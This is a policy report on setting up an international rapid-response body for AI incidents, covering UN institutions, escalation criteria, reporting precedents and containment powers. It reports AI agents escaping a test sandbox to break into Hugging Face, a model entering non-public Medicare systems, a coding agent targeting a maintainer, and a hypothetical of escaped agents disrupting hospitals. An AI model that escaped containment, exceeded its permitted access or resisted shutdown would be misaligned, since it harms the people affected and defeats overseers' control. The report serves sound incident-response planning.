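# International rapid-response bodies for AI incidents: mandate, funding and authority

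## What a rapid-response body would do, and what exists today

An international rapid-response body for AI incidents would be an organisation, or a standing arrangement between governments, that could act within hours or days when AI causes serious harm across borders. None exists as of December 2026. The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI and a yearly conference on how to govern it, and a group of governments runs a network of testing institutes, but none of them has the legal power, money or staff to intervene in an emergency. A former chief of staff at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, asked in IPS Journal in October 2026 who is in charge if something goes wrong with AI. The writer had first asked this several years earlier and still had no answer.

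Governments began to take the question more seriously after July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that plans and carries out long tasks without a person directing each step.

### Incidents, and what counts as a response

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm or nearly does. The definition covers development because a system can do damage before its maker releases it. It also covers near misses, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres also wants countries to disclose so that they can learn from one another, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

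This definition is broad. Most of the events it covers would never need an international team, and some would not suit one. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that AI harms often lack the clear boundaries of a reactor accident or a disease outbreak. A cyberattack may spread into the safety procedures of a biology laboratory. A model may partly succeed in copying itself out of its developer's control, leaving it unclear how much danger remains. Psychological harm may build up slowly among vulnerable users. A rapid-response body could act on the first two cases, but it could do little for people whose harm takes years to show.

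Response is the work that starts once an incident is under way: finding out what is happening, warning others, stopping the system and helping those it has hurt. Three other kinds of work are easy to confuse with it:

- Standard-setting lays down in advance what developers ought to do.
- Scientific assessment gathers the evidence on a risk and publishes a judgement, usually over months.
- Routine inspection checks a site or a model against a rule, on a timetable that both sides know.

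One organisation can do several of these jobs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for example, writes safety standards, inspects nuclear sites and helps states in emergencies. But the jobs require different powers. Scientists can wait for good evidence, and inspectors can schedule their visits. A responder has to act while people still disagree about the facts, and it is much harder to get states to permit that.

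In October 2026, about 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems with advanced hacking abilities and keep a registry of serious security incidents, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. Standards and a registry would help a rapid-response body, but neither would stop an incident in progress, for example by shutting down a server. Yann LeCun, another prominent researcher, did not sign and has argued that the recent incidents mostly reflect engineering failures, not a threat to human existence. He may be right, but an engineering failure can still leave a hospital without its records, so the dispute over causes bears more on how large a body states should fund than on whether they need one.

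Mengesha accepts that prevention should still come before response for the gravest risks, but argues that even prevention that works 99% of the time leaves failures, and that AI companies' safety policies contain little about how companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and governments would work together after one. Mengesha proposes a registry rather than a response team. Each of these actors would file plans in advance, in the form "if this happens, we will do that", and a public authority would look for gaps and conflicts between them. Mengesha thinks this openness might improve coordination a good deal without any legal commitment. That is possible, and the registry would be cheap to try, but the support for it comes from nuclear safety, public health and infrastructure protection, where, as Mengesha concedes, the participants had decades to build trust. A published plan is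 also of limited use when a government denies that the event it covers has happened.

### What exists in December 2026

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the closest thing to a world body on AI. The UN General Assembly created it in August 2025 through resolution 79/325 (*Terms of reference and modalities*, 2025). The Panel has 40 experts who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They produce one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and shorter thematic briefs when they see a need. The Assembly gave them no right to demand documents, enter premises or issue orders.

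The Panel's first brief gives a fair idea of what this arrangement can deliver. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* on 21 September 2026, about two months after the Hugging Face break-in. The brief drew on the two companies' disclosures, wider research and an outside investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The Panel concluded that AI failures can cross borders and that no single country or organisation sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern, but it made no recommendations. Its conclusions are a good argument for sharing incident reports internationally. Two months is quick for a scientific committee, but the agents had long since stopped by then, and the Panel had depended on others for its facts.

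Resolution 79/325 also set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments, companies and other groups meet for up to two days a year. The first full session took place in Geneva in July 2026, and the next is due in New York in 2027. Its main achievement so far is broad participation. Guterres said that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never before taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The output is a summary by the two co-chairs. In 2027 the co-chairs will also consult governments on "common understandings", which will feed into a wider UN review of digital policy. A state that needed help the week after a session would have to wait about a year for the next one.

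Both bodies deal only with non-military AI, and the Assembly may decide during that same review whether they continue. In a blog post that WSOC-TV quoted in September 2025, Isabella Wilkinson of Chatham House, a London think tank, called them "a symbolic triumph" but said they would probably be "mostly powerless" in practice. Her forecast has held up on emergencies, but the Assembly never asked the two bodies to handle them.

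Outside the UN, AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI models, have formed a network. It dates from November 2024, and its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. By July 2026 the network had finished its first guide for outside evaluators. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the guide as covering how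 to choose benchmarks, make results comparable and draw out what a model can really do. It names more guidance of this kind, with particular attention to agents, as the next task.

These institutes employ people any responder would want to borrow. But the network has not taken on any duty to warn, investigate or assist, and an institute's access to a model can depend on another government's goodwill. Until October 2026, the Trump administration was blocking American laboratories from giving the British institute early access to their models, as CNA also reported.

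The newest proposal comes from a summit that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. Guterres asked governments to develop a shared AI risk management framework within a year, with independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents. Countries would use it to build up their own safety arrangements. Three days before the summit, his technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said of the framework, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation" (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* describes the summit's closing text as a political appeal without firm funding pledges and reports no sign of a commitment from Washington or Beijing. Two other appeals of 2026, the Finnish-Norwegian call and the Paris Call, also lack an emergency team, and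 the incident channel that the United States and China announced in September connects only those two governments.

### Who decides what at the United Nations

If the specialised AI bodies cannot act, the UN's general machinery might. Three parts of it matter here.

The UN Security Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten members that serve two-year terms. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Council can impose measures that bind every member state once it finds a threat to peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. No other UN organ has comparable power over governments. A decision needs nine votes in favour, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it, unless the matter is procedural. Abstaining does not count as a veto.

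It is unsettled whether the Council should handle AI incidents. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) includes the suggestion that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, which is the Council's responsibility. The United States and China, which both hold a veto, took different positions when the Council discussed the subject in September 2026. The United States rejected international controls on AI, while China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

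The General Assembly has 193 members, each with one vote and no veto. It can create bodies such as the Panel, and it decides the UN's budget, but it can mostly only make recommendations to governments. In November 2026 one of its committees adopted a Russian text on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions (CNews, *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ*, 2026), and the full Assembly was to consider it in December. Western opposition could not stop the text in committee, but a final vote in favour would not oblige the 57 opponents to change what they do.

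The Secretary-General runs the UN's staff and can bring a threat to the Security Council's attention. He can telephone ministers, offer to mediate and speak in public, but he cannot give orders to a state or a company. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will inherit the framework proposal.

The UN is funded by assessed and voluntary contributions. An assessed contribution is a payment that a member state owes by law, at a percentage the Assembly sets in a table called the scale of assessments. The regular budget and peacekeeping have separate scales. Sums that are due and unpaid are called arrears. A voluntary contribution is a payment that a state, company or foundation chooses to make, often for a purpose it specifies, and it can stop when the donor loses interest. The Assembly provided no new money for the Panel and the Dialogue. It told the Secretary-General to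 support them within existing resources and invited donors to add voluntary contributions. Guterres's proposed fund for building AI capacity in poorer countries is at an even earlier stage. Its target is about three billion dollars in initial pledges, Berliner Zeitung reported, and the summit text names no donors.

### The test case

Each design choice has to work in the following hypothetical incident. A developer in state A is testing a group of AI agents in what it believes is a sealed environment. The agents escape to rented servers in states B and C, and from there they disrupt hospital computer systems in state D. The hospitals start turning patients away. State A is a permanent member of the Security Council, and its government disputes the facts and says nobody has shown that the agents came from the developer.

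| State | Part in the incident | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| A | Home state: its law governs the developer | The developer's logs, the model and the people who understand it |
| B and C | Hosts of the rented servers | The power to have those servers shut down |
| D | Place of the harm | The hospitals and the evidence inside their systems |

D faces the emergency but has little power to end it. It can see hostile traffic from B and C and ask them to cut it off. They might do so within hours if they believe D and have people on duty, but by then the agents could have moved to another host. Only A can compel the developer to say how the agents work and whether more copies are running. If A denies responsibility, it may not be lying. Tracing software through rented machines is hard, and a careful government might want better proof before it accepts blame for closed hospitals abroad.

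D may also lack the staff to make its case. Gill, citing the World Bank, said high-income countries have 500 incident response teams in total, while low-income countries have six. There are roughly three high-income countries for every low-income one, but that explains only a small part of the gap.

At Bridgetown, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed that an AI laboratory should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank. She also agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" over the models it uses, as a condition of sale. The switch would not help in the test case, because D bought nothing from the developer and the agents are not running in D.

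Existing institutions would give D little immediate help. A could veto any binding Security Council measure. The General Assembly could pass a recommendation, the Secretary-General could appeal to A, and the Panel could publish a good brief some months later.

### The decisions in order

Anyone designing a body that could do better has to settle six things, and the order matters because each answer narrows the next.

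1. The trigger: what must happen, and on whose word, before somebody has to notify the body or the body may act. D's hospitals are in trouble well before anyone can prove why.
2. The mandate, meaning the list of things the body may legally do. It could run from passing on warnings to requiring B and C to shut servers down.
3. Authority: who approves an action, and whether A can block it.
4. Money, which has to be available on the first day of an incident and cannot depend on the consent of the state under suspicion.
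5. Staff and safeguards. The body needs people able to read A's logs, a legal route to those logs, and limits that stop it from leaking secrets or shutting down the wrong machines.
6. Adoption: how to persuade states to accept all this, including those that expect to find themselves in A's position.

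## Deciding which incidents trigger a response

The trigger has two thresholds, which a designer has to set separately. The first determines when a developer or a government must report an incident. The second determines when the body may act on it, for example by sending investigators or asking a host country to shut down servers.

The thresholds for different responses should differ because some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose p is the probability that an incident is serious, L is the harm that a response would prevent if it is, and C is the burden of responding. Responding is worthwhile when p × L is greater than C, or equivalently, when p is greater than C/L. An unnecessary report takes a duty officer an hour or two. If missing a serious incident would be a thousand times worse than that, a government should report anything with more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of being serious.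 Shutting down a data centre is a greater burden because it also cuts off innocent customers. If the shutdown would do a fifth as much harm as it would prevent, the body should wait until p passes 20%.

Those numbers are illustrative, and nobody can estimate p well in the first hours of an incident. But the thresholds are far enough apart that even large errors wouldn't change the conclusion. State D in the test case should be able to report its failing hospitals when it only suspects that AI agents are involved. If it first had to prove where the agents came from, it would have to wait for evidence that state A holds.

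### Eight criteria for escalation

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, wrote criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. They started with 27 candidates from AI law and from the rules for health, finance, cybersecurity and nuclear safety, and kept eight that recurred across several of those fields. Assessors apply the eight in order and reach one of three results: "escalate" if countries need to coordinate, "alert" if sharing information or offering help is enough, and "discard" if no international response is necessary.

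1. AI causation. Assessors decide whether AI was a causal factor and record how confident they are. If it was not, they discard the incident.
2. Scope. They also discard incidents that existing law excludes, such as military ones. The framework adds no exclusions of its own.
3. Immediate escalation. Three kinds of event go straight to "escalate" even if nobody has confirmed any harm: AI assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model; and a developer's loss of control.
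4. Pattern. Assessors look for earlier incidents with the same root cause within a set period. If they find some, they judge the whole cluster together.
5. Harm. They identify the type of harm and then rate its severity. Level 4 is "severe" and level 5 is "catastrophic".
6. Spread across borders. They decide whether containing the incident takes international coordination. An incident that meets this test and reaches level 4 gets the result "escalate".
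7. Irreversibility. They check whether permanent damage in one country has effects in others. This means looking at whether anyone can contain the incident, regain control, restore the technical systems and return society to its earlier state.
8. Near miss. A narrowly avoided incident gets an "alert" if it exposed a failure that could affect other systems or countries.

Gomez and colleagues left out intent because responders rarely know it at the start. This is sensible because D's hospitals need the same help whether the agents escaped by accident or somebody sent them.

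The test case would reach "escalate" at the third criterion if the assessors accept that the developer lost control of its agents. State A would probably dispute the first criterion by denying that the developer's AI was involved. Recording a level of confidence helps because the assessors don't have to answer yes or no, but somebody still has to decide how much confidence is enough.

### How the criteria performed on ten incidents

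Gomez and colleagues then tried the criteria on ten incidents. For each one, they worked out whether it would have led to escalation, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time. They also varied the facts, such as how many countries were affected or whether the developer's data was available.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | A Chinese-linked espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code; sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence; the planting of Russian disinformation in AI training data |
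| Alert | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
| Discard | An alleged ricin plot in India; the Israeli military's reported use of AI to pick targets; OpenAI's alleged failure to alert authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events in which AI played an obvious part, such as the espionage campaign. Five of the ten incidents qualified for escalation, which suggests that the criteria can separate cases. But the same people wrote the criteria and scored the incidents, and no outside panel had decided beforehand which incidents deserved escalation. The exercise is decent evidence that assessors can use the criteria, but weaker evidence that the resulting decisions are right. Gomez and colleagues accept that other assessors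 might disagree with them, and they recommend exercises with a wider group.

Some of the results look unreliable. The Grok images and the psychological harm both scored level 3 in several categories of harm and level 4 in none, and the scale has no way to combine categories. Yet both passed the severity test once the assessors had grouped the individual cases. Elsewhere in the paper, the Grok images rate 4 to 5 in aggregate. These scores are hard to reconcile, and the assessors seem to have relied partly on their own judgement that the harm was severe. They may well have been right, but a government that wanted to block a response would cite the scale.

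The coding agent raises a similar problem. Gomez and colleagues listed it as a loss-of-control incident but gave it only an alert, although a developer's loss of control is supposed to trigger immediate escalation. Nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model behind it, which may explain why they didn't escalate it, but a treaty would still need a tighter definition.

The ricin plot is the most worrying result for the test case. It was as serious as any on the list, but nobody had confirmed that AI played a part, so the result was "discard". A government in A's position could try to get the same result by withholding the developer's logs.

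### Why existing rules miss incidents

From this exercise Gomez and colleagues drew four faults in the way current rules decide what counts as a reportable incident.

Many rules apply only after harm has occurred. Under the EU's AI Act, all four categories of "serious incident" require harm to have happened, with a partial exception for breaches of fundamental rights. Under SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death, injury or property damage, yet a developer that detects a theft can't see what the thief does next. SB 53 has one trigger that doesn't require confirmed harm, which applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Gomez and colleagues would require earlier reporting when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger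 and the damage. The test case meets all three conditions from the moment the agents escape.

Rules also tend to treat each incident separately. SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and has no provision for combining several. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures at financial firms, is better because it requires firms to group related incidents that share a root cause. An international body would need a similar rule, because if agents disrupted one ward in each of forty hospitals, the disruptions might look like forty minor faults.

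A third fault is a threshold that is too hard to apply in practice. The AI Act covers infringements of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so a developer would have to list those obligations and work out how a breach of each would show up in its data. SB 53's thresholds are clear but very high. An incident has to kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage to property. A cyberattack that causes real distress to 10,000 people could fall below both. DORA's thresholds are more practical. They include effects on more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, a duration of more than 24 hours, effects in at least two EU countries and a loss above €100,000.

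In the test case, officials could count affected hospitals and countries on the first morning, while a reliable count of deaths might take weeks. DORA's approach is therefore the better model, although a body meant to act within hours could not wait to see whether an outage lasted 24 hours.

The last fault concerns harm that has no clear beginning or end. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. They live in many countries, so a trigger based on cross-border harm would either stay on permanently or never come on. Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing from banks, which track their usual fraud losses and escalate when losses exceed an agreed limit. For AI, that would require common definitions of harm and regular data from developers, who now publish it only occasionally. A rapid-response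 body is poorly suited to this monitoring, but the UN's scientific panel could track the normal level and tell the body about a sudden jump.

### Precedents in health and nuclear law

States already accept duties to report some emergencies to one another. The International Health Regulations, the main treaty on the spread of disease, have a short list of conditions that a government must always report to the World Health Organization (WHO), even if there is only one case: smallpox, SARS, polio caused by the wild virus and human influenza of a new type. For any other event, officials answer four questions:

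- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

Under the International Health Regulations, a government must report an event to the WHO within 24 hours of assessing it if the answer to at least two of four set questions is yes. The WHO's Director-General decides later, and separately, whether to declare an international emergency.

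The health rules also cover governments that stay quiet. The WHO can use reports from other sources and ask the government concerned to verify them, and it must send at least an initial reply within 24 hours. States must also pass on, as far as they can, evidence of some health risks outside their own territory. Both provisions would help D, since it could report the incident itself and A would have to reply within 24 hours of being asked to verify the report.

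States created a similar duty in nuclear law after the Chernobyl disaster. Reactor 4 exploded on 26 April 1986, and workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later, before the Soviet government had announced the accident. By September states had adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a government to notify the IAEA and the countries that may be affected "forthwith", even if nobody has been hurt, when an accident has released radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release may cross a border and affect another country's safety.

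The convention has weaknesses that an AI treaty could easily copy. It sets no deadline in hours, and the government that had the accident is the first to judge whether the release matters abroad. Reporting is optional for accidents outside the convention's list, which leaves out nuclear weapons. If an AI treaty had a similar gap for military systems, A could avoid its duty by describing the agents as part of a defence project.

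Both precedents also rely on evidence that AI incidents may lack. A laboratory can test for smallpox, and Sweden could measure Soviet fallout without Soviet help. No comparable test exists to detect loss of control or identify who made a group of agents. So an AI treaty should copy the short list of events that always require a report, but give stronger rights to the states that are harmed.

### The Hugging Face breach

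The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July 2026, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack.

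Gomez and colleagues did not assess this breach, and they might apply their criteria to it differently. By 20 July there was good evidence that AI had caused the attack, and no military exclusion applied. The agents had left a test that was meant to contain them, and OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to connect the agents with it. That looks like a developer's loss of control, which would mean immediate escalation.

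On a narrower reading of "loss of control", the breach would probably be classed instead as a near miss, with an alert. It seems to fall below level 4 for harm, and both companies have their headquarters in the United States, so the case for international coordination is weaker. The choice between a full international response and a warning to other governments would depend on the meaning of "loss of control", which nobody has defined.

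The pattern criterion might have strengthened the case. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service during internal training and evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the two intrusions had the same root cause, assessors could have treated them as one cross-border cluster, provided they knew about the Australian intrusion.

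A reporting deadline also achieves little if it starts only when the developer understands what has happened. A 24-hour deadline starting from OpenAI's finding would have expired on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended. Hugging Face could have reported the attack by 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. That would still have been too late to stop the attack, but a warning might have helped other companies check their systems before OpenAI contained the agents.

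### The Grok images

In December 2025, users of xAI's chatbot Grok found they could upload photographs of real people and have it generate images of them undressed. Some of the people were children. At the peak, Grok produced about 6,700 such images an hour, according to figures from AI Forensics that Gomez and colleagues cite.

The assessors rated individual images at level 2 or 3 on their scale. None of the automatic triggers applied, since Grok was following its users' instructions. The case reached "escalate" only because the assessors grouped the images by their common cause and judged them together. If the rule had been to assess each image separately, an official could have reviewed them all without finding a reportable incident.

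Aggregation solves the classification problem, but it would have solved little else in the Grok case. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* describes a quick but scattered response. Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok, Britain opened an investigation, French authorities raided X's Paris offices, and California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter. The company then blocked the images only in places where they were illegal. Governments noticed the harm within days, but none could stop it outside its own territory. Just Security recommends that national AI safety institutes exchange data on cross-border harm within 24 to 48 hours. Legal power over xAI would have been more useful here than faster data exchange, because anyone could already see the images.

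### Who has the evidence, and who must report it

Most AI incidents are less visible than the Grok images. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers are usually the only ones who can see the early signs of danger, and they have the least reason to report them. Hospitals and police may see the harm but not what caused it. But OpenAI apparently had the evidence of the Hugging Face breach for days before it understood what had happened, so a duty to report would work better if developers also had to look for signs of danger.

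A few places have introduced deadlines for AI developers. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the main ones, which appear below beside the health and nuclear rules.

| Rule | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Health Regulations | Governments | A listed disease, or an event with two yes answers | 24 hours after assessment |
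| Early Notification Convention | Governments | An actual or likely radioactive release that may matter abroad | "Forthwith" |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Developers that sign it | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Developers that sign it | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| California's SB 53 | Large AI developers | An imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
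| New York's RAISE Act | Large AI developers | A safety incident | 72 hours |

The EU code is voluntary, though developers that don't sign must show another way that they comply with the AI Act. New York's law takes effect only in January 2027. None of the three AI rules gives another country a right to the information. If A had a law like SB 53, the developer might tell A's government within a day, but D's government could still hear nothing.

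The gap is wider at the national level in the United States. Lee and Hedlin explain in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. Two bills on this, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress. The accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 does not require them to report to regulators and sets no deadline. A new federal group, the Super Intelligence Force, is working on ways to report breaches and cyberattacks, but it cannot enforce its recommendations.

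China has more rules. Companies must assess many AI services before release and report incidents, Zhang and colleagues write, and official guidelines sort AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. But Lee and Hedlin find that responsibility is split among several agencies, some of which lack technical staff. Many of the people with the right skills work at research institutes that cannot demand a company's records. In both countries, the government may not know about an incident and so be unable to tell a foreign government about it.

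### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have nevertheless agreed to warn each other. The United States first proposed alerts about AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026), published on 21 September. By the end of that week, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to set up a channel and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The two official texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are similar, but the American one refers to "SI incidents" and the Chinese one to "AI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) mentioned the channel in one sentence, without explaining how it would work.

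In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a direct channel for the US and China to alert each other to serious incidents and said that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes found that neither government had said publicly which incidents would qualify, who would staff the channel or what either side would have to do after an alert. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wondered whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash.

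Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI. The United States had not yet published its own account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared. Bessent later said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but no written statement included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

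The Taiwanese outlet United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that China and the United States had confirmed their next AI dialogue for 27 November. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng reportedly led the first round in September. Whether the November session took place is unconfirmed.

The channel could still be valuable, since a prompt call might prevent a dangerous mistake. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, worries about AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, because neither government has a clear way to assure the other that such an intrusion is not a deliberate attack. But an official deciding whether to call Beijing needs a written threshold, and so far nobody has published one. If A in the test case were the United States or China, the channel would also not help D, which is not part of it.

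### False alarms and missed incidents

A low threshold for reporting will produce many false alarms. Suppose the body receives 1,000 reports, five of them serious, and uses a quick check that catches 95% of serious incidents and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would flag about 55 reports, and about 50 of those would be minor. These figures are invented, but any system that looks for rare events has this problem, and staff who see too many false alarms may start to ignore real ones.

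A false alarm can also hurt the country or company it concerns. Investors may sell a developer's shares before anyone has checked the facts, and a rival government could file a report just to see the developer's secrets. Fear of such harm gives governments a reason not to report incidents. The EU code tries to reduce this fear by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Gomez and colleagues note that international aviation rules require no-blame investigations of near misses. Keeping early reports confidential would also help.

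It is better to accept many reports and be stricter about how the body acts on them than to raise the reporting threshold. Staff can close a mistaken report in an afternoon, but an unreported incident could leave AI agents spreading for days with nobody looking for them. The body could request that logs be preserved on a plausible suspicion. It should have evidence from at least two independent sources before cutting off servers, unless the harm is both severe and growing.

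In the test case, D would report within the first hours that several hospitals had failed and that hostile traffic was coming from B and C. The body would ask A for a reply within 24 hours, as the WHO does in an outbreak. Meanwhile the hosting companies in B and C could examine their own machines. If they found agents attacking the hospitals, the body would have enough evidence to act against those servers, even if A still denied that the agents came from its developer.

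## Deciding what the body may do

Once an incident meets the threshold for a response, the body needs legal powers to deal with it. The mildest is passing on a warning, which few governments would mind. The strongest is making a developer, a cloud company or a state suspend an AI system. The table orders five possible powers by how far they intrude on states.

| Power | Whose consent it needs | Legal basis |
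|---|---|---|
| Relay warnings | The sender's, if the information is confidential | An agreement between agencies, or a General Assembly resolution |
| Give technical help on request | The state that asks and the state that sends the team | A treaty that settles costs, immunity and liability |
| Establish facts | The state whose territory or records the investigators want to see | A General Assembly resolution, or a treaty in which states accept visits in advance |
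| Recommend measures | Nobody's | The body's founding treaty or resolution |
| Require a suspension | That of the states concerned, given in advance, unless the Security Council orders it | A treaty backed by national laws, or a binding Council decision |

The order is only approximate. Investigators who study log files that D sent them don't intrude on anyone, while a public call to suspend a named company's model could seriously damage that company. States don't have to grant all five powers at once, and could start with warnings and help and debate the rest later.

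### Who can stop a running AI system

Even a body with the strongest power would rarely stop a system itself. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, lists what an advanced AI system depends on to operate at global scale: data centres, networks, power, robots and production facilities. Companies and governments control all of these. In the test case, four parties could intervene:

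- The developer can end the test and cut off any agents that still rely on its own machines. It can't do the same to a copy that runs entirely on somebody else's.
- A cloud host can switch off the servers it rents out, but it has no control over agents that have moved to another provider.
- A network operator can block traffic between the agents and the hospitals. The agents keep running, and the block may also cut off legitimate users.
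- The home state can order the developer to act and to hand over its records. Its orders have no direct force over servers in B and C, whose own governments would have to step in.

An international body would therefore normally persuade or require one of these parties to act. Otherwise its staff would have to break into computers in B, probably violating B's law, without knowing who else was using them. The hosting company can check, and might find that a clinic in B runs on the same hardware.

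The developer is sometimes the wrong party to approach. If it has published a model's weights, anyone can download and copy them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that nobody can then recall them. A suspension order would stop only the developer's own copy, and the body would have to rely on the hosts and networks to stop the others.

Gruetzemacher divides the response into two stages. Containment cuts the system off from the machines and networks it needs. "Threat neutralization" then removes the danger before anyone restores service, since the same agents could otherwise start again. In the test case, B's hosting company shouldn't reconnect its servers as soon as D's hospitals recover. The body's mandate should include helping the company check the servers first.

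Gruetzemacher recommends different ways of containing a system depending on whether it is working against the people trying to stop it. For accidents, he recommends automatic cut-offs that operators set up in advance, like trading halts on a stock exchange. For a hostile system, he recommends steps of increasing severity that somebody has to authorise, ranging from closer monitoring and isolating particular targets to shutting down power supplies.

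This helps keep a response in proportion, and the test case belongs at the mild end. But Gruetzemacher does not explain how to detect an incident or verify what is happening. In the first hours, nobody in D would know whether the agents were resisting control or were stuck on a badly designed task. Responders would do better to begin with a step that suits either case, such as isolating the rented servers.

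Gruetzemacher also argues that automatic cut-offs are fairly easy politically. That is plausible within one company or country, but his most severe class includes shutdowns across several jurisdictions, which governments would have to negotiate in advance like any other treaty commitment.

Several 2025 reports from RAND, an American research organisation, address related questions. According to Gruetzemacher, Somani and colleagues emphasise readiness and coordination among the many parties, Boudreaux and colleagues concentrate on the institutions a response would need, and Vermeer examines global technical options that include shutting down the internet. A shutdown would do enormous damage and, in the test case, would cut off the hospitals that responders were trying to help. Gruetzemacher sets geopolitics aside but notes that dealing with a system that has spread around the world will require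 countries either to coordinate or to violate other countries' sovereignty. The main purpose of an international body is to make that coordination possible.

### Warnings and help on request

To relay a warning, the body needs little more than a staffed office and a list of telephone numbers. It would pass D's report to B, C and other countries with large hosting industries, since the agents might move there next. It could remove the names of hospitals and companies if D wanted to keep them confidential.

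Even this would be an improvement for many countries. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, assesses how well 24 countries have prepared for risks from advanced AI. Fewer than 30% of them (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for sharing risk information across borders and holding joint exercises. The assessment relies on public information, so it may miss confidential arrangements between intelligence services, though those would probably not help a hospital in D.

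For technical help, states could copy a system that they already use for nuclear emergencies. They adopted the Assistance Convention on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. The Centre for International Law's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) gives the full text. The procedure is as follows:

1. A state that needs help asks another state or the IAEA. It can do so even if the accident began somewhere else, and it describes the help it needs if it can.
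2. Each state that receives the request must promptly decide whether it can help, and on what terms. It is free to say no.
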